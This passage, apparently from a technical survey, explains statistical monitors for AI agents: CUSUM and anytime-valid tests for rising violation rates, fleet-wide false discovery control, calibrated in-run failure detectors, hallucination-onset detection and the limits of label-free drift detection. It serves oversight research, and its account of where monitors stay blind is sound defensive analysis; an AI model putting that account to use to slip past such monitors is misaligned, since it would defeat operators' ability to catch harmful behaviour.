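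Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with anytime-valid tests that compare new scores with a fixed set of reference data. In one simulation, the average score rose by one standard deviation. An earlier test, which adjusts a single running bet, had a median delay of 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. For the later change, a version that restarts at every observation detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the earlier test took 245 to detect as many. In another experiment, the researchers switched from clean to corrupted photographs after 8,000 images. The median delay was 51 images with restarts and 245 without.

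### Why a lifetime guarantee slows detection

Better weights can reduce the delay, but no method with a lifetime guarantee can stop it from growing. A 5% lifetime limit has to cover every episode the agent ever runs. Suppose the operator wants to catch any change within 100 episodes. Episodes 1,001 to 2,000 divide into ten windows of that length. The first false alarm can fall in only one window, so the windows' probabilities of containing it add up to at most 5%, and at least one window has a probability of 0.5% or less. Among the 1,000 such windows between episodes 100,001 and 200,000, at least one has a probability of 0.005% or less.

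To keep the false-alarm probability of a window down to q, a detector has to demand a log-likelihood ratio of roughly log(1/q). The smallest q shrinks in proportion to the time already passed, so the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of that time. Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, then for every large t there is some change time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least of order

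log(t/α)/D,

where D is the average evidence per observation after the change. This holds even if the detector knows both distributions exactly. The theorem includes a factor of about a quarter, so it describes how the delay grows better than how long it is.

CUSUM avoids this limit because it has no lifetime budget, so its false-alarm probability per window is the same in the tenth year as in the first. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that the same statistic can provide either guarantee. The operator gets a guarantee on the average run length if every account starts with one unit of money, or on the lifetime error rate if the starting amounts add up to at most 1.

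A lifetime limit can make the average detection delay infinite if the operator doesn't know the normal rate and treats any constant rate as normal. An agent that has always had a 10% rate must then have at least a 95% chance of never causing an alarm. If an agent's rate rises from 2% to 10%, there is a tiny chance that its earlier episodes happened to contain so many violations that the rate seems constant. In that case the alarm may never come, and any chance of an infinite delay makes the average infinite. Saha and Ramdas therefore give a delay that the detector will probably not exceed. The problem doesn't arise with a known null rate of 2%.

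Many deployments have an end date, if only because the operator will replace the model. Saha and Ramdas prove that a detector with full-unit accounts and an alarm threshold of A has at most an m/A chance of a false alarm in the first m episodes. For a 5% limit over 10,000 episodes, A must be 200,000, which gives a first-order delay of 145 episodes whenever the change occurs. The lower bound on delay in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) has the same form, growing with the logarithm of the horizon plus the logarithm of one over the false-alarm probability. If the deployment will end but nobody knows when, the operator can use the CUSUM from Huang and Veeravalli's *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (2024), whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time.

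### What an alarm and a miss cost

The choice between the guarantees depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer spends half an hour reading transcripts and then lets the agent continue, an occasional false alarm does little harm. In the case above, the CUSUM raises about one false alarm a year at 100 tasks a day and detects the change roughly 90 to 120 episodes sooner than the weighted restarts. At a 10% violation rate, the earlier detection prevents seven to ten violations.

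In the running example, multiplying the ARL by e (about 2.7) adds 12 episodes to the detection delay, and in 12 episodes a bad agent commits about one more violation than a normal one. So if real changes come once every N episodes and a false alarm is as bad as c violations, the total harm from false alarms and late detection is lowest when the ARL is about c × N. For example, if a real change comes every 10,000 episodes and a false alarm is as bad as five violations, the ARL should be about 50,000 episodes.

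If a false alarm is as harmful as 1,000 violations, the rule gives an ARL of 10 million episodes, or more than 270 years at 100 tasks a day. A false alarm might be this harmful if it shuts down a hospital's booking agent or leads the operator to accuse a supplier of secretly changing a model. A CUSUM with this ARL would need about 145 episodes to detect the rise to 10%, which is still no more than the lifetime tests need after 1,000 normal episodes. Speed is therefore not a reason to prefer a lifetime test if the operator can trust the independent 2% model.

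The better reasons concern how far the model can be trusted and what an alarm means. The CUSUM's ARL of 10 million holds only if episodes are independent, while the lifetime limit allows dependence. An e-detector also allows dependence, but to guarantee an ARL of 10 million, its total must reach 10 million before it raises an alarm, which takes about 190 episodes by the first-order formula. When false alarms must be very rare and the model is in doubt, the two guarantees lead to about the same detection delay.

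An alarm from a lifetime test is also stronger evidence for an outsider, such as a regulator, than a CUSUM alarm, because a healthy agent has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the lifetime test. The credibility of a CUSUM alarm depends on how common real changes are. If real changes come every 10,000 episodes and false alarms every 33,800, about three alarms in four are genuine.

An operator can run a CUSUM and a lifetime test on the same scores, using the CUSUM to decide when to call in a reviewer and the lifetime test to justify suspending the agent.

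The lifetime guarantee ends at the first alarm. If the operator investigates, finds nothing and starts a new test with a fresh 5%, the total risk grows with every restart. Zhou and colleagues face this problem when an agent retrieves one stored answer after another from memory and each must pass a test before use. If every candidate had the full error allowance, a bad one would eventually pass, so they divide one allowance among the candidates. This raises the evidence needed for the j-th candidate by about 2 log j.

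### Many agents and many metrics

False alarms add up across a fleet. If an operator monitors 1,000 healthy agents, each with a 5% lifetime error rate, the expected number of false alarms is at most 50 in total. If the operator instead runs a CUSUM with an ARL of 33,800 tasks on each agent, and each agent completes 100 tasks a day, the fleet produces about three false alarms every day.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowance equally among the 1,000 agents. Each agent gets 0.005%, so its balance has to reach 20,000 instead of 20. This raises the log threshold by log 1,000 and adds about 82 episodes to the delay.

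An operator who only wants to know whether anything in the fleet has gone wrong can average the agents' e-values. If no agent has changed, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average, however strongly the agents depend on one another. Raising an alarm when the average reaches 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm within the 5% limit. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, one agent with an e-value of 20,000 would trigger the alarm, as would 20 agents with e-values of 1,000 each. Averaging never raises the alarm later than Bonferroni's correction, and it is faster when a shared cause, such as a faulty model update, affects many agents, but it does not identify which agents are affected.

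The same method works for several metrics on one agent. Scores for refund errors, privacy breaches and rudeness come from the same episodes, so they are rarely independent. In the worst case, only one of five metrics changes, and its balance must then reach 100, which adds 19 episodes to the delay. Multiplying the five balances would accumulate evidence faster, but it is generally valid only if the metrics are independent.

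To find the bad agents, the operator can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged agents that are in fact normal. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, use the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The operator sorts the K balances from largest to smallest and finds the largest r for which the r-th balance is at least

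K/(αr).

The operator then flags the top r agents. With 1,000 agents and a 5% limit, the thresholds are 20,000 for one agent, 10,000 for two, 6,667 for three and 5,000 for four. Suppose the four largest balances are 30,000, 11,000, 7,000 and 4,000, and the rest are negligible. The procedure flags the top three agents, while Bonferroni's correction flags only the first.

If the operator flags r agents, each normal agent among them contributes 1/r to the false share. Its balance E is at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most αE/K. The expected value of E is at most 1 for a normal agent, so each normal agent adds at most α/K to the expected share, and K agents add at most α. This proof does not require the agents to be independent.

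However, each balance must remain a fair bet given everything the operator has seen, including the other agents' episodes. Suppose a payment tool breaks and ten agents fail within a minute. An eleventh agent that uses the same tool now has far more than a 2% chance of a violation, so its balance may be a fair bet given its own history but not given the fleet's. Dandapanthula and Ramdas state this condition explicitly, and it is the easiest one to violate when agents share tools and models.

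False discovery control also conflicts with a finite ARL. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no agent ever changes, an operator who waits for the first alarm is certain to get one, and every agent it flags is normal. Raising the ARL delays this false alarm but doesn't prevent it. Balances with a lifetime guarantee, such as the weighted restarts, avoid the conflict but detect late changes slowly. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty in earlier procedures, whose thresholds have risen high by the time a late change occurs.

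Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, "error over patience", which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. An operator who wants a 5% false discovery rate over at most H episodes per agent allows an error of 0.05/H per episode and applies the same procedure to Shiryaev–Roberts totals. With 1,000 agents and 10,000 episodes each, the first flagged agent needs a total of 200 million. Reaching it takes about 227 episodes by the first-order formula, regardless of when the change occurs. If 50 agents change together, each needs a total of only 4 million, which takes about 180 episodes.

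In simulations with 100 streams and changes at fixed times, this method found more true changes and reported them sooner than a CUSUM-based procedure adjusted to the same error limit. Bayesian methods did better when the change times followed the pattern they assumed.

### The two families side by side

The table shows each method as set up in the running example, where the normal violation rate is 2%. The first two rows are sequential tests and the last two are change-point detectors. Weighted restarts test for a change at an unknown time, as change-point detectors do, but have the guarantee of a sequential test.

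| Method | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Statistic | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | Rate of 2% throughout | Rate of 10% throughout | Likelihood ratio with an upper and a lower boundary | Chosen false-alarm and miss probabilities for each test | Usually accepts an agent whose rate is below the 5% break-even rate |
| Anytime-valid test with an open alternative | Chance of a violation never above 2%, given the past | Any of a range of higher rates, from the start | Balance of divided or learned bets | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Very slow if the change follows a long normal period |
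| Weighted restarts | Chance of a violation never above 2%, given the past | Switch to a higher rate at an unknown time | Sum of likelihood ratios from every start, with weights adding up to 1 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Delay grows with the logarithm of the change time |
| CUSUM | Independent episodes at a rate of 2% | Switch to 10% at an unknown time | Largest log-likelihood ratio over all starts, never below zero | Average run length, with the shortest worst-case delay for that run length | Certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and slow for changes smaller than planned |
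| Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector | Chance of a violation never above 2%, given the past | Switch to a higher rate at an unknown time | Sum of e-processes, one started at each episode | Average run length at least equal to the threshold | Certain to raise a false alarm eventually if episodes are independent at 2%, and sooner than CUSUM at the same threshold |

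## Detecting failure within a single run

The monitors compared so far track an agent across many episodes, and even the fastest need about 30 episodes to detect a rise in the violation rate from 2% to 10%. An operator who wants to stop a bad refund before the money is sent has only the steps of one run, perhaps five or ten. Steps must therefore provide much more evidence than episodes do in the running example. To reach a likelihood ratio of 20 within ten steps, the log-likelihood ratio must rise by 0.3 per step on average, whereas it rises by only 0.084 per episode after the violation rate increases from 2% to 10%.

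### A ratio learned from past runs

*E-valuator*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, compares how probable a run's verifier scores are among failing runs and among successful ones, with success as the null hypothesis. The notation is easy to misread, because the label is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The null density is therefore p₁ and the alternative is p₀, the reverse of the usual convention. After step t the statistic is

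Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ).

The alarm threshold of 1/α from Ville's inequality is valid only for the true densities. Nobody knows these, and the joint distribution of ten dependent scores is hard to model directly. Bayes' rule turns the problem into one of prediction. For each step, the operator trains a separate classifier on past runs with known outcomes. The classifier takes all the scores up to that step and returns gₜ, the estimated probability that the run will succeed. If π is the share of runs that succeed,

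Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 80% of the refund agent's runs succeed, and after the third step the classifier estimates a 50% chance of success. The ratio is 1 × 4 = 4, so scores like these are four times as common among failing runs as among successful ones. The ratio reaches 20 when the estimated chance of success falls to one in six.

Since π is fixed, Mₜ rises exactly when gₜ, the estimated chance of success, falls. Raising an alarm when Mₜ exceeds a fixed value is therefore the same as raising one when gₜ drops below a fixed level. The classifiers combine the evidence over time and set the weight given to earlier scores.

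### A threshold from successful runs

The classifiers make errors, so the estimated ratio is not exactly a fair bet and a threshold of 1/α may let through too many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold from data:

1. The operator sets aside successful runs that played no part in training the classifiers.
2. For each of these runs, the operator computes Mₜ at every step and keeps only the largest value.
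3. The operator sorts these maxima and takes one near the top as the threshold.

A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold. Using one maximum per run therefore accounts for repeated testing, regardless of how many steps the run has or how strongly they depend on one another. The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because it comes from the calibration runs rather than from Ville's inequality.

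The guarantee has two error parameters. At most a share α of successful runs will trigger an alarm, except with probability δ, which covers the risk that the calibration runs were unrepresentative by chance. The two parameters also determine how many runs the operator needs. The most cautious available threshold is the largest of the n maxima. With α at 5%, even that is too low if all n maxima fall below the level that 5% of successful runs exceed, which happens with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. For this to be no more than a δ of 5%, n must be at least

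log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4,

so the operator needs 59 successful runs. With 58, the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless units comes from the same calculation, as do the figures for stricter limits in Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*. The last column of the table assumes that 80% of runs succeed and that half of the labelled runs go to training the classifiers, as in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments:

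| Limit on false alarms (95% confidence) | Successful runs needed for the threshold | Labelled runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 73 |
| 5% | 59 | about 148 |
| 2% | 149 | about 373 |
| 1% | 299 | about 748 |

These are minimums, and a monitor calibrated on so few runs misses more failures than necessary. With 59 runs, the threshold is the largest maximum, which a new successful run exceeds an average of 1 time in 60, or 1.7%. With 500 runs, the operator can use the 17th-largest maximum, which raises the average false-alarm rate to 3.4%, closer to the permitted 5%.

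The false-alarm probability, averaged over calibration samples, is at most α + δ, so an operator who wants one overall limit needs α and δ to sum to no more than that limit. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine tenths of the limit and δ to one tenth. For an overall limit of 5%, α is 4.5% and δ is 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs.

### Power and tokens saved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, three for mathematics (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three for question answering (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and their verifier was a small Claude model that estimated the chance of success after each call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and its verifier was a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps. The verifiers ranked a successful run above a failing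 one in only 59% to 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The method kept false alarms below the chosen limit on all six datasets. Among the monitors that did so, it caught the most failing runs or tied for the most. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Monitor | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ratio, threshold from maxima (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
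| Latest verifier score, threshold from maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Learned ratio, randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Alarm when the verifier's stated chance of success is below 40% | 60% | 84% |

A limit of 40% is far higher than most operators would accept. The first two rows are also not quite comparable, because the threshold on the latest score had a false-alarm rate less than a third of the allowed rate, which explains part of its lower power.

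The last row shows that a stated probability cannot replace calibration on whole runs, and this holds even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An operator who stops every run with less than a 1% chance then stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-probability group is so large.

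Stopping failing runs early also saves tokens, though the savings were modest. On MATH, the agent with the monitor kept 86% of its original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would, on average, keep 86% of the accuracy and use 86% of the tokens. The paper's best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### One threshold on the raw score

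*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from July 2026, describes a monitor that needs no classifiers. The operator picks a single threshold λ, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below it. This design is nearly the same as the one in the second row of the table above, but the new paper judges it more favourably.

The researchers calibrate λ in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over possible calibration samples. It allows the highest λ for which

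(calibration alarms + 1) / (n + 1)

is within the limit, where n is the number of safe calibration runs. With 100 such runs and a limit of 5%, up to four may trigger an alarm, and 19 runs are enough to use the method at all. The second way gives the same kind of high-confidence guarantee as E-valuator and is stricter. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow only one alarm.

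They compared both versions with E-valuator, giving every monitor the same scores and calibration data. The first test used the MATH problems, answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. The other two tests concerned harmful output. In one, Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier, scored conversations in which people tried to provoke a model. The other used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and a classifier trained on it to judge harm token by token.

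On MATH, the high-confidence version of the single threshold caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator with a calibrated threshold. Both single-threshold versions caught the most failures on FineHarm, while E-valuator caught the most on the provoked conversations. The single threshold raised alarms earlier in all three tests, and on MATH it did so after about half of the solution. E-valuator with Ville's 1/α threshold exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits on Mistral, which confirms that an estimated ratio needs a calibrated threshold.

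The difference in speed comes partly from how the researchers measured it. They averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches failures with late symptoms gets a longer average. They report that the E-valuator monitors caught more wrong answers on MATH, but much later.

The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the classifier had been trained for the task, and stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. The researchers also tried a signal that doesn't require running a separate verifier, the lowest probability the model itself assigned to any token in a step. On Mistral's solutions, with false alarms limited to about 30%, power fell from over 90% with the reward model to around 50% with this signal, whichever monitor they used.

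The two papers used different models and verifiers on MATH, which may explain why their results on the single threshold differ. The verifier in the second paper scores each step given all the previous steps. If it does this well, its latest score already summarises the run, and the earlier scores add little. With a weaker verifier, the classifiers can gain more from using the whole sequence of scores.

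An operator can also calibrate λ on failing runs, to limit the share of failures missed instead of the share of good runs stopped. This causes more false alarms, and how much they matter depends on how often the agent fails. For example, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and 50% power would raise 45 false alarms and 50 correct ones in 1,000 runs of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent succeeded only 26% of the time, the monitor would raise 13 false alarms and 370 correct ones.

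### A threshold for each step

Scores may change systematically as a run proceeds, so one fixed threshold may not suit every step. For example, a refund agent's success may look uncertain at the first step of every run, good or bad, so a threshold that suits the fifth step would stop too many runs at the first. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, therefore calibrates a threshold that varies over time, again from successful runs.

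Setting a separate threshold for each check brings back the problem of repeated looks, because limiting the error rate at each check doesn't set the error rate for the whole run. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds jointly. After each of the first six rounds of interaction, a probe (a simple classifier on the model's internal activations) predicts whether the run will fail. They search 46,656 combinations of thresholds for the one that saves the most tokens on validation data while letting a target share of successful runs pass all six checks. Because such a wide search can pick a combination that does well on the validation data only by chance, they require a pass rate two percentage points above the target. An operator who needs a formal guarantee can freeze the chosen combination and test it once on fresh runs.

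The experiments covered three small open models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop. When the checks aimed to let 90% of successful runs finish, they saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. At a target of 97%, they saved between 7% and 32%. Savings of 60% are possible only if failing runs use most of the tokens, so the checks would save much less for an agent that usually succeeds.

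The probes worked from the first round, when a monitor of outward behaviour was barely better than chance. The behavioural monitor became informative around the third or fourth round, after more than a third of the runs had ended. But probes require access to the model's activations, which an operator who uses a model through an API doesn't have.

### When accumulating evidence helps

Accumulating evidence helps when several steps each carry a little of it and enough of those steps remain after the fault begins. Many agent runs meet neither condition. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reviewed failed dialogs and agent runs and found that only a small fraction of turns, usually late ones, were highly relevant to the failure. If a monitor waits for confirmation after such a turn, the run may end first. By contrast, many of E-valuator's alarms on MATH came right after the first step, when there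 was no earlier evidence to combine.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a memory of earlier steps helps a monitor predict failure. The monitor is a small recurrent network that carries a summary of the run from step to step and predicts failure within a chosen number of further steps. On a standard measure of how well the scores pick out failing runs, it beat a version without memory by 2.4 percentage points on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and by 0.5 on SkillsBench. It did worse than that version by 2.4 points on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and by 1.8 on TerminalBench.

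The monitor detected between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark, with its alarm threshold set on successful runs to give a 10% false-alarm rate. Two older methods detected 81% or more on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to prevent much.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that the number of steps left after a fault begins has a clear effect on detection. Dubey trains the monitor only on healthy runs. It records three channels at each step: a numerical summary of the agent's output, the uncertainty of its tokens, and details of its action such as the tool, the time taken and any error. A network predicts the next step's values, and a CUSUM for each channel adds up the prediction errors, less an allowance for normal error. The alarm uses the highest of the three totals, so the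 other two channels can't dilute a fault that appears in only one. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest totals reached in healthy runs, usually at the level that 5% of those runs exceed.

Dubey compared this monitor with a memoryless one, which measures how unusual each step is on its own, in 1,002 runs with injected faults. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points higher when four to eight did, and 40 points higher when nine or more did. The monitors also differ in other ways, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.

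In a collection of agent failures that Dubey had not compiled, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the fault, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more. At the 5% false-alarm setting, the accumulating monitor caught 4.8% of all the failures, about what random alarms at that rate would catch. It caught 51% of the failures that continued for at least nine steps, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor.

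### The onset of a hallucination

Change detection can also work at the level of tokens, where a single answer provides over a hundred observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first hallucinated token as the change point. It uses 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the passages that the source documents don't support. Of these answers, 943 contain at least one such passage. Hallucinations last about 11 tokens on average.

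A recurrent network reads 33 features of each token, including how well the text follows from the sources and how probable the model found the token. It returns the estimated probability p̂ₜ that the token is hallucinated. The detector feeds the log-odds of that probability into a CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + log(p̂ₜ/(1 − p̂ₜ)) − k).

The constant k is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful and for hallucinated tokens, so the sum tends to fall before the onset and rise after it. The log-odds replace the log-likelihood ratio, which nobody can write down for 33 related features. Itkin first tried the direct approach, a CUSUM based on bell-shaped distributions fitted to each feature separately, which had a delay of about 41 tokens.

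The table compares three detectors at an average run length of 100 faithful tokens:

| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token, no accumulation | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token, no accumulation | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the linear score with a non-linear one, which cuts the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding a CUSUM to the non-linear score cuts it by another 4.5 tokens. The recurrent network's further gain of 1.9 tokens is within the noise.

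The 11.5-token delay makes the detector look faster than it is because it excludes the three quarters of onsets that the detector missed. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens, depending on the detector. Even when the detector catches an onset, the delay is about as long as the average hallucinated passage.

The setting of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also loose. An answer has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came at a steady rate, roughly 70% of faithful answers would trigger at least one. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of faithful answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

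Itkin estimates from the features that each hallucinated token carries 3.5 units of evidence. By Lorden's bound, a detector with an average run length of 100 would then need at least log 100 / 3.5, or 1.3, tokens to detect a hallucination. The learned score captures only 0.78 units per token, which raises the bound to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score doesn't help because it changes the signal and the noise in the same proportion. Adding a feature based on whether repeated answers to the same prompt contradict each other didn't help either. All the results come from one collection of texts, and the 3.5 estimate relies on a simplified model of the features.

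### From alarm to rollback

An operator doesn't have to stop a run when it triggers an alarm. Dubey rolls flagged runs back to an earlier step and lets the agent continue from there, so a false alarm requires some extra computation but doesn't lose the whole task.

The rollback results depend heavily on what triggers the alarm. In the live test of the CUSUM monitor, Dubey injected each of five kinds of fault into five runs. The monitor raised 21 alarms, each followed by a repair attempt, but retrying fixed only the runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and only four of those five. When a tool was broken, the retry called the same broken tool again. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the alarm still helped somewhat, because the run ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

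The paper's larger repair result comes from two fixed checks, without a statistical monitor. One recomputes the agent's stated total from its tool results, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the healthy runs (17%). On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms.

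Dubey then rolled back 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Running the agent again from there recovered 16% of them, the share due to luck. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the correct value, recovered 45%. This raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so none were broken. Giving the agent the details of the error recovered 36%, which is not clearly better than a plain retry after correcting for the five kinds of message tested.

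For the refund agent, a rule that compares the refund with the order total would likewise be a better first defence than a CUSUM. But fixed checks catch only errors that someone has thought of and can write a check for, so the statistical monitor remains useful for loops, drifting goals and other faults with no simple test.

### What the calibration runs must represent

Every calibrated threshold in this section depends on the assumption that a new successful run is like another draw from the pool of calibration runs. The operator therefore needs runs with known outcomes, from the same agent, tools, settings and mix of tasks as in deployment. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of customer requests that are missing from the pool, and it no longer holds if the agent or its inputs drift.

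The CUSUM monitor can fail when only the agent's model changes. Dubey calibrated it on one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs and ranked failing runs no better than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one in about 89% of pairs.

The number of runs can overstate the amount of evidence in the pool. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs of each model on the crafting game, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. They kept all attempts at a task on the same side of every split, so the probes could not score well by recognising tasks. As with Gao's units, 59 successful runs from repeated attempts at ten tasks don't support a 5% limit for new tasks.

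The labels also determine what the monitor treats as normal. Huang and colleagues took 265 runs that τ²-Bench had scored as successful and checked them against five rules for using retail tools, and 21 broke at least one. A threshold calibrated on such runs permits some violations that an operator may want to catch. For the refund agent, labeling runs by whether the customer got the right amount would give a different threshold from labeling them by whether the agent followed the policy.

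Once the monitor is live, it also limits which new labels the operator can collect, because if every flagged run is stopped, nobody learns which of them would have succeeded. The remaining successful runs all have maxima below the threshold, so recalibrating on them alone would lower the threshold each time and stop more good runs. To avoid this bias, the operator has to let a random sample of flagged runs finish, in a sandbox if their actions could do harm.

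## Drift without labels

To calibrate a threshold for single runs, an operator needs past runs with known outcomes, and a CUSUM on violations needs a verifier that recognises them. After deployment, operators often have neither. A customer who received the wrong refund may complain a month later or not at all, and the verifier may check for the wrong problems. The monitor still receives scores, but these can change when the amount of harm doesn't, and vice versa.

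### Harm that leaves no trace

Let X stand for everything the monitor receives about an episode: the customer's request, the agent's actions and the verifier's scores. Let Y be 1 if the episode did harm and 0 if it did not. Three premises lead to a limit on every monitor of this kind:

1. The monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from X alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers.
2. The probability of harm given the observations, P(Y | X), can change while the distribution of the observations, P(X), stays the same.
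3. If the distribution of X stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from X.

After such a change, an alarm is exactly as probable as if nothing had changed, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives this argument for a single observation. The argument extends to a sequential test if X stands for the whole stream of observations, and it holds whether a person or a neural network designed the statistic.

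Suppose the company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but customers don't know and nobody updates the refund agent or the verifier. Requests, refunds and scores look the same as the month before, but 10% of episodes now break the policy instead of 2%. The CUSUM with its threshold at log 100 still receives a reported violation rate of 2%, so it raises an alarm only by chance, after about 3,400 episodes on average. By then the agent has committed about 270 more violations than it would have at the old rate.

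The observations can also shift without harm. In December, gift returns might rise from 10% to 40% of requests. Customers write longer messages and the agent looks up more orders, but it handles gift returns as well as any others. A test for changes in X will raise an alarm even though the operator has nothing to fix.

Experiments are consistent with the argument. In *Label-Free Detection*, changing only P(Y | X) left every proxy measure exactly the same in both domains tested. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected several kinds of drift into about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. A combination of proxy measures detected drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, but missed it when only P(Y | X) changed. The proxy measures could hardly have detected changes in P(Y | X) alone, because those tests held the inputs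 fixed. The tests do not show how often real changes leave proxy measures unaffected.

An operator can overcome the limit only by adding to X or by assuming a link between X and harm. In the refund example, a verifier that reads the current policy before each check would have reported the new violations, and the CUSUM would have detected them in about 51 episodes.

### Ranking each score against the past

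Conformal test martingales detect changes in the observations without requiring the operator to know their normal distribution. The null hypothesis is exchangeability, which means that every order of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard construction:

1. The operator gives each episode a number for how strange it is, such as a judge model's estimated probability of a violation.
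2. The new score is ranked among all scores so far. With n earlier scores, its p-value is

 p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1),

 where the new score counts as equal to itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so p is uniform between 0 and 1.
4. A bettor multiplies the balance by h(p), where h is a function chosen beforehand whose average over that range is 1.
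5. The operator raises an alarm when the balance reaches 1/α.

Prinster and colleagues use h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε to −1 bets on small p-values, which come from unusually high scores, and setting it to +1 bets on large p-values. Suppose four of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one, and p is 4.5%. With ε at −1, the bet multiplies the balance by 1.455. A p-value of 50% would leave the balance unchanged, and one of 90% would multiply it by 0.6.

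The rank of the newest score does not depend on the order in which the earlier ones arrived, so the p-values are independent, and every bet is fair even when the bettor uses earlier p-values to choose it. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. When the null was "some constant but unknown violation rate", no bet on the raw scores could make money, but the conformal bettor avoids this problem by looking only at the p-values.

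The betting function should suit the scores. With yes-or-no scores and a history of 2% violations, each new violation has a p-value below about 2%. A function that equals 5 for p-values below 2% and 0.918 above is equivalent to the familiar bet on a 10% rate. The straight-line bet of Prinster and colleagues never exceeds 1.5, and even at its best size, evidence would accumulate about a tenth as fast after a rise to 10%. It works better with graded scores, where a change shifts many of the ranks.

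Exchangeability is also a strong assumption about normal behaviour. If disputed refunds cluster on Mondays, or the agent slowly improves as its memory fills, the order of the scores matters and the null is false. The bettor's wealth can then grow even though nothing is wrong. Like PITMonitor, which also bets on ranks, the test may never detect a change that it does not detect early.

### WATCH and harmless changes in the inputs

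A standard conformal martingale would probably raise an alarm over the December gift returns. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to avoid alarms over such shifts. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis from health records. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, whose risk is lower and easier to predict, the monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm. But if a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis more common in children, the same records lead to different outcomes and the model needs retraining.

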